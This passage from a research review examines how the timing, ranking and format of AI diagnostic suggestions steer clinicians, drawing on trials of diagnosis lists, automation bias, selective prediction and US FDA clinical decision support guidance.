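Older research on family doctors raises the opposite concern, that the anchor is the physician's own first impression. Physicians think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those diagnoses shape which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Making physicians commit to a first impression before they see alternatives could therefore strengthen it.

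*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness by asking a researcher for information over the phone and reading the replies on a screen. One group had no help. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses right after reading why the patient had come. A third group saw a list only after entering a diagnosis, and could then ask more questions or change their answer.

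The early list was close to an equal-weight display. The software shuffled it separately for each GP because the researchers feared that people would ignore diagnoses near the bottom. The list had 17 diagnoses on average, far more than an AI chatbot would normally give, and it stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

| | Diagnoses correct | Odds ratio against no list (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
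| No list | 63% | – |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

GPs who saw the list early did better than an unaided group, but those who saw it late did not do detectably better. This is some of the best evidence for showing physicians unranked options, because the list gave no hint of which diagnosis was most likely. A random pick from 17 diagnoses would be right about 6% of the time, so the list must have worked by reminding GPs of possibilities that they then investigated.

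This trial doesn't establish that an early list is better than a late one. The estimates for the two overlap a good deal, and the lists differed in content as well as timing, since the late one left out diagnoses that the GP's own questions had already made unlikely. The early list also included the right diagnosis for every patient, so the trial could not show whether an unranked list that omits it would reduce accuracy, as a ranked list of five seems to have done among radiologists.

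A follow-up study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), tested the idea in a working records system. Thirty-four London GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients, six with their usual software and six with a prototype that listed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses. The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 49.5% of consultations without the prototype and 58.3% with it (odds ratio 1.41, 1.13 to 1.77).

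The prototype gave some diagnoses more prominence than others. It grouped them as common, uncommon or rare, shuffled them only within each group, and moved them up or down as the GP entered symptoms. It also prompted GPs to record far more findings, about 12 per patient rather than fewer than two. That extra care may explain some of the improvement, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the list. Practice may also have helped, because all the GPs used the prototype in their second session, although the researchers found no sign that accuracy improved over the course of either session.

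Another advantage of early lists is that physicians see them without having to ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses on request, in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. In another study, physicians diagnosed 12 cases unaided and then consulted Isabel. The average number of important diagnoses they left out fell slightly, from 5.06 to 4.61.

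An unranked list shown early and a single AI answer shown late thus address different anchors. The list gives the physician more options to consider before she has a favourite, while showing the single answer late protects a favourite she already has. Everett and colleagues' trial doesn't settle which anchor matters more, because it varied the timing of a ranked list from a strong model. None of these studies compared an early unranked list with an early single answer.

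### Less time, more weight on the AI

Both remedies require physicians to think more, which they may not have time to do in a clinic. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they judged half the images under a time limit.

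The AI improved participants' performance overall. The researchers also found a 7% automation bias rate, their term for how often participants abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. They note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%. A time limit made the errors from these reversals larger but did not make the reversals more common.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a statistical model related to the weight of advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Under time pressure, the AI's influence grew, but the expert's own estimate remained slightly more influential than the AI's. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

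The AI's influence is not enough to confirm anchoring bias, although the researchers treat it as confirmation. Suppose an expert and an AI are each typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates will typically be off by about 7 points (10 / √2), and no other weighting does better. Relying more on the AI under time pressure can also be sensible, because a hurried estimate is less reliable. The larger errors under a time limit are better evidence of a problem, since they suggest that hurried experts were worse at noticing when the AI was far off.

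The 7% warrants the same caution as the lost diagnoses in the ear study, because some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI. How many is unknown, since no group repeated the task unaided.

### What clinicians say they would use

The six Danish ophthalmologists whom Bach and colleagues interviewed had reason to worry about extra steps. They screen people with diabetes for eye damage while the patients wait at the hospital, and they must finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images. Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 patients each.

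Besides "consider the opposite", the researchers' prototype included two other remedies for anchoring, "hear the story first" and "decision justification". Judging by their names, the first has a doctor take in the case before settling on an answer, and the second has the doctor give reasons for a decision. Participants thought the extra steps might help them concentrate through a long day and would be more useful in complicated cases. That suggests using the steps selectively, but the doctor or the software would then have to recognise complicated cases in advance, and a confident wrong answer can make a complicated case look simple.

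The interviews also revealed a limitation that no change in timing would fix. The hospital's AI looked only for diabetic eye disease, not for glaucoma or tumours, so a doctor could consider the opposite of "no diabetic damage" and still miss a tumour.

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians work through complex cases and asked them about using AI by typing to a chatbot, reading an on-screen display, and speaking. The clinicians tried the chatbot and looked at sample displays, but only discussed voice. They expected spoken answers to be a poor fit for decisions because a listener can't skim them or jump back to a lab result.

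The clinicians mostly used the chatbot to look up facts, and in about 70% of encounters they scanned the answer for a number or a drug name without reading it through. One talked through a complete antibiotic plan before asking for a dose. Physicians like this one judge first without any software forcing them to, then use the AI to check a detail. The alternatives the chatbot offered in the same reply rarely changed their minds, so they could also leave an equal-weight list unread.

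Some of the clinicians' preferences conflict with equal weighting. One clinician, shown diagnoses that the chatbot had sorted into likely, less likely and rare, asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Several rejected percentages as useless or falsely precise. The clinicians liked seeing all the options and their drawbacks on one screen, partly because they could quickly spot a leading option. They disliked having to click or zoom to find information.

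In the second half of the study, five clinicians wrote a note to a specialist, summarising the case and their question, and gave it to the chatbot as a prompt. They engaged more closely with the reply than the first seven clinicians had, checking whether it captured the main problem and fit the patient's constraints. Writing the note is a mild form of cognitive forcing, and it fits normal work because doctors write such notes anyway. The comparison is loose, though, because different clinicians took part and the researchers guided the second group more closely. A note that names a suspected diagnosis could also steer the AI, as the clinicians' lists did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues.

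Clinicians may not keep up in routine practice the extra steps they tolerate in a study. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that some general practices in a trial used the device less over time because it added steps to routine care and did not work well with their records software. A cognitive-forcing screen would also add a step for every patient.

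### Measured times

Asking physicians to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion added only about a minute per case in Everett and colleagues' trial, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time among their radiologists.

| Comparison | Average time | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI first or physician first (Everett and colleagues) | 631 or 688 seconds per case | 57 seconds, could be chance |
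| GP consultation without or with a list (Kostopoulou and colleagues) | 13.7 or 14.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes, could be chance |
| Lay people labelling photographs with one AI label, or with ten labels or a set | About 20 minutes for 16 photographs | Slightly longer with several labels |

Six of the physicians assigned to answer first did not always follow the instructions, for example pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised their group's average to 723 seconds per case and the difference between groups to 92 seconds, which is less likely to be due to chance. Answering first as instructed therefore probably adds closer to 15% to the time spent on each case.

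The list may still lengthen consultations, even though the measured difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the GPs' consultations runs from 0.3 minutes shorter to 1.7 minutes longer. For a GP who sees 30 patients a day, the average increase of 0.7 minutes would add about 20 minutes a day, and the upper limit would add about 50. These GPs had 10-minute slots and were already overrunning without the list.

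None of these studies compared how long clinicians took when given one AI diagnosis with how long they took when given several, so the extra time can only be estimated indirectly. Reading a few extra names takes seconds, but reading the reasons for each takes longer. In the radiology experiment, the list of five was about 146 words longer than the single diagnosis, which adds about 37 seconds at 240 words a minute. That assumes physicians read all the text, which the clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues watched seldom did.

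Following up the extra diagnoses could take more time than reading them. In the 2014 trial, GPs who saw 17 possibilities did not detectably ask for more information or take longer to gather it. With the prototype, GPs ordered an average of 2.8 tests per patient, compared with 2.5 without it. The interval for that difference runs from about half a test fewer to 1.2 tests more, so it includes an extra test for every patient, which would take a clinic far more time than half a minute of reading.

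## Designing AI outputs that steer less

Every list of diagnoses has a length and an order, so a designer can't remove every influence on the clinician who reads it. Which influences to accept depends on what the display is for.

### Three meanings of "not steering"

A designer who promises not to steer clinicians could mean any of three things:

- Clinicians make the same choices as they would without AI.
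- Clinicians can still reject the AI's advice when it is wrong.
- Clinicians reach the right answer more often.

Leaving clinicians' choices unchanged can conflict with improving their accuracy, because an AI output that never changes a choice can't correct a mistake. The early unranked list that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested made GPs more accurate, which it could do only by changing some of their diagnoses. It would therefore count as a failure if the design goal were to leave choices unchanged.

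Accuracy can also conflict with the ability to reject bad advice. A display that persuaded radiologists to copy GPT-4's single diagnosis every time would have raised their average accuracy, but they would have copied its mistakes in the quarter of cases where it was wrong. Steps that reduce the influence of bad advice can do the same to good advice, as the flags in the crisis-hotline experiment seemed to do.

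For diagnosis, accuracy is the most sensible goal, provided that researchers also report it separately for cases where the AI is wrong. When no option is medically better than another, it makes more sense to aim for AI output that leaves the choice unchanged.

### When equal weight is accurate

Suppose two antidepressants are about equally likely to help a patient, but one more often causes weight gain and the other more often causes insomnia. The better drug depends on which side effect the patient would rather avoid. Ranking either drug first would imply a medical reason that doesn't exist, so presenting them with equal weight is accurate. The physician could also enter the patient's priorities using sliders like those Kleinerman and colleagues tested.

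However, the designer can't assume that two drugs are comparable for every patient. Bupropion can trigger seizures, so it isn't comparable to sertraline for a patient with epilepsy, even if the two are equally good choices for most people.

A patient's values don't affect which disease she has. If one diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right and two others have 5% each, showing all three in identical type suggests they are equally likely. As the earlier example with hidden probabilities showed, this lowers accuracy when the model's ranking is sound and the physician's own evidence is weak.

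Rare but dangerous diseases are a separate problem, because a physician should test for them long before they become the likeliest explanation. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of testing someone who has it, and *C* the cost of testing someone who doesn't. If the test is reliable, it is worth doing when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

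p > C / (B + C)

If finding a dangerous disease does 99 times as much good as a needless scan does harm, the physician should order the scan whenever the chance of disease is above 1%. She can't apply this rule to an equal-weight display, because it doesn't show the probability. A ranked list might show the probability, but it would put the dangerous disease at the bottom.

### An output for a patient with chest pain

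Suppose a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with burning chest pain that began suddenly after a meal. His electrocardiogram (ECG) is normal, and so is his first blood test for heart damage. An AI system names acid reflux as the most likely diagnosis, with a probability of 50%. The model also gives a combined 28% to three conditions that could kill him, but a single-answer display leaves them out. (The patient and his probabilities are invented.)

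Suppose an AI tool gives equal weight to five possible diagnoses for a patient, including aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A physician who took the five to be equally likely would put the chance of dissection at 20%, even if the model's estimate were 0.5%. If her threshold for ordering a scan were 1%, she would scan every such patient. If she knew the model's estimate, she could start with a cheaper check, such as comparing the blood pressure in the patient's two arms.

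A redesigned output might look like this.

| Diagnosis | Chance | Findings for | Findings against | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: heart attack or unstable angina | 24% | Age, high blood pressure | Normal ECG and first blood test | Second blood test |
| Dangerous: pulmonary embolism | 3.5% | Fast pulse | Normal oxygen level, no leg swelling | Recent surgery or long journey |
| Dangerous: aortic dissection | 0.5% | High blood pressure, sudden onset | Pain has not spread to the back | Blood pressure in both arms |
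| Acid reflux | 50% | Burning pain after a meal | Antacid did not help | Earlier episodes |
| Muscle or rib pain | 16% | Lifted boxes yesterday | Pressing on chest does not hurt | Pain when twisting |
| None of these | 6% | | | |

The display includes every diagnosis above 10%, plus any dangerous one that is likely enough to justify a cheap check. The fault-tree experiments support listing more than the top one or two diagnoses, while Hirt and Markman's results are a reason not to add far-fetched ones. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgment.

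*Order.* The dangerous diagnoses come first, and each group runs from most to least likely. This order is also a judgment, since no experiment with clinicians has isolated its effect. There is evidence on grouping, however. Judging by the order menus that Tannenbaum and colleagues tested, giving each dangerous condition its own line will probably lead clinicians to order more tests for those conditions. The designer accepts this steering because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a needless blood test.

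The case for showing probabilities rests more on calculation than on trials. No experiment has compared how clinicians respond to the same diagnoses with and without probabilities, and some of the people Rahdari and colleagues interviewed did not want percentages. Before showing probabilities, the hospital should check them against its own records. For example, if the model gave a group of past patients about a 24% chance of a heart attack or unstable angina, about 24% of them should have had one or the other. If the probabilities fail that check, the display should omit them.

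*Findings for and against.* This choice has the most support, though all of it is indirect. The step-by-step reasoning that helped radiologists explained only one diagnosis, and the car mechanics and dealers had to think of objections themselves. The entries are short, so the whole table has about 100 words and takes about 25 seconds to read. Each finding should link to its place in the patient's record. In the trial in Pakistan, this would have exposed the invented electromyogram, because the record had no electromyogram to link to.

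The "Still to check" column follows a recommendation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that software should show clinicians what is unknown about the patient as well as what is known. The recommendation appears in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides by Faruq and Deoras (2026).

A "none of these" entry may do little by itself, since students underused the equivalent category in the fault trees. Its percentage should be how often the model's lists omitted the right diagnosis for past patients, not the probability left over after the listed diagnoses. If this model's lists omitted it as often as GPT-4's did in the radiology experiment (20%), a figure of 6% would give false reassurance.

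The word "dangerous" warns the physician of a risk without telling her to order a scan. Judging by the crisis-hotline flags, it will probably influence her less than an instruction would, whether the warning is right or wrong, so choosing it over an instruction is another judgment.

If the patient is stable, the software could also ask the physician to record her own diagnosis before it shows the table.

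### Showing nothing when the model is unsure

Another way to protect clinicians from bad predictions is selective prediction, in which software withholds the outputs most likely to mislead and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Its supporters often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

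Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing, and chose treatments. Everyone worked without AI on the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. The second group first had to pass a quiz checking that they understood the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

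The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had marked for hiding, on which the model was right about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

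Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and hiding them restored 8 of those points. For treatment, hiding them restored only 5 of the 11 points lost. The benefit came from fewer false alarms, as clinicians missed about as many conditions whether the predictions were hidden or shown.

Missed diagnoses were 18% more common with hidden predictions than with no AI (46% against 39%), a difference that could be due to chance. Missed treatments were 35% more common, which was statistically significant. Tiredness or practice may explain some of the increase, since the cases without AI always came first.

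Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, despite the quiz. They also suggest that conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Their third explanation, that the message made cases seem harder and prompted slower, more error-prone thinking, is less convincing because average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale. If the chest-pain display left the probability of pulmonary embolism blank, a physician might likewise take that as a reason not to worry about the condition.

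Hiding wrong predictions seemed to help physician assistants and nurse practitioners most. Their diagnostic accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw wrong predictions and recovered to 66% when the software hid them. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% and recovered to 63%. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups was larger than chance would produce.

The study also shows how an average can hide harm. Clinicians' accuracy on the model's other predictions, which were mostly right, was 80% without AI and 85% with it. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the misleading ones hidden. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the display that showed everything, even though it lowered clinicians' accuracy by 10 points where the model was usually wrong.

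Real software would hide predictions less accurately. The researchers chose the 28 misleading predictions by hand, out of 135, because they knew the right answers. A rough calculation shows how good a real detector would have to be. Hiding a misleading prediction gained 8 points, and hiding a sound one would presumably lose the 5 points that it adds. If *q* is the share of hidden predictions that are misleading, hiding helps on average when

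8q > 5(1 − q), or q > 38%

Only 21% of the model's predictions were in the misleading set, so hiding predictions at random would do more harm than good. A detector based on the model's own confidence could exceed 38% and still miss the model's confident errors.

### US rules on single recommendations and lists

Regulators also have to decide when software supports a clinician and when it directs her. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support is not a medical device in the United States if it meets all four of these criteria:

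1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the waveform of an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The distinction matters to developers because a device may need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell it. FDA has published guidance, which is not legally binding, on how it applies the criteria.

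FDA's September 2022 guidance allowed a list of options, ranked or unranked, to count as a recommendation, but not a single specific diagnosis or treatment. The agency reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a consultancy's transcription of the document, shows that FDA cited one source for this, a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. That is little support for a rule about medicine, and the later radiology experiment found weak evidence of the opposite effect.

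The law firm Cooley, in *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023), considered this part of the guidance perhaps its most significant change. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

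FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29, without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. FDA staff explained the current policy in a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" still does not count as providing a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements (enforcement discretion).

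The table assumes that the software meets all the other criteria.

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Not a device | Not a device |
| One recommendation when several options are appropriate | Device | Device |
| One recommendation when only one option is appropriate | Device | FDA does not enforce device rules |
| Single risk score | Device | FDA does not enforce device rules if one score is clinically appropriate |
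| Support for a time-critical decision | Device | Device |

FDA also dropped its claim that single answers may cause more automation bias than lists. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the agency removed its discussion of automation bias, but it did so only in the section on recommendations. In Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcription of the reissued document, the section on independent review includes the definition of automation bias and the warning about urgent decisions.

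Neither version of the guidance favours weighting options equally, since ranked and unranked lists both qualify. A developer could satisfy this part of the guidance with a large, highlighted first choice and four alternatives in small type, even though clinicians might respond to that display much as they would to a single answer.

The 2026 exception also depends on who decides that only one option is appropriate. One of FDA's examples is software that usually lists several diagnoses but gives just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". FDA sets no percentage threshold for "highly improbable". If the software relies on its own probabilities, the exception has the same weakness as a prediction set with one label, because it also covers cases where the model assigns a high probability to a wrong diagnosis.

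Many of the AI systems in the experiments would count as medical devices however they displayed their output, because they analyse scans, skin images or ECG recordings. Developers who offer a list of options also still have to explain it. In an example from 2022, FDA classed software that ranked treatments for depression as a device, partly because it did not identify which studies best matched the patient.

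The chest-pain display would probably be a device too. FDA gives the example of software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. It counts as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Replacing that output with a list might make it less specific, but the decision would still be time-critical. FDA considers whether the clinician has time to review the basis for the recommendation, so an emergency setting does not by itself make a decision time-critical.

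Developers also need to check which version of the policy they are reading. FDA's online tool for working out whether software is a device includes *Is the Software Function Intended to Provide Clinical Decision Support?*, which still gave the 2022 interpretation at the end of May 2026. Under that interpretation, a risk score does not count as a recommendation.
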